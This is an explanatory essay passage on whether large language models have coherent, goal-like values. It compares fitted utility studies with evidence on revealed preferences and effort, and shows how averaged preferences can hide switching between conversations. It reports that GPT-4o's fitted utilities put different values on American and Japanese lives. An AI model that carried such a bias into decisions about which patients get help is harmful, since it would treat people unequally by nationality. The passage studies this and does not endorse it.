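People who think large models have coherent values can argue that critics demand more consistency from models than humans manage. At least half of the people who answered Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire about holidays were inconsistent on 7% or more of the groups of three packages. The comparison is rough, because the holiday packages were more alike than the 500 outcomes, but it is fair to ask why a few reversals should count against a model and not against a person. The fitted utilities also pass one test of a useful objective, since two numbers for each of 500 outcomes are a far shorter description than a list of answers to 124,750 questions. On this view, the remaining inconsistencies come mostly from noise, near-ties and the limits of small models, and they should keep shrinking, as coherence arguments predict for capable agents.

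Sceptics can accept all these figures and still argue that an objective should also predict what an agent does in new situations and lead it to act to bring the outcome about. Models often didn't choose an option more frequently after it was slightly improved, and they didn't work better when promised an outcome they preferred. A ranking that a model gives when asked but doesn't otherwise act on is more like an opinion than a goal.

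The evidence supports the first view for large models' answers to questions about fixed lists of outcomes, and the second for effort. Choices between tasks fall in between. They determine what the model does next, and they were more consistent in capable models, at least for the Quora-style questions. But a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found only moderate consistency in models' revealed preferences.

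Fitted utilities therefore predict well which of two familiar outcomes a model will pick, unless the two have similar utilities or the set of options changes. They predict poorly whether a small improvement to one outcome will change the model's choice in a particular comparison. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives is more of a reason for concern if someone asks the model to decide which patients get help, because that decision closely resembles the questions used to estimate the rate. It is no reason to expect worse translations for American patients.

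If a model switches between rankings, its average preference may not describe any single conversation. Suppose it favors protecting children over doctors in 60% of conversations and doctors over children in the other 40%. The pooled answers show a mild preference for children, but each user who asks once gets a firm answer, and for two users in five that answer favors doctors.
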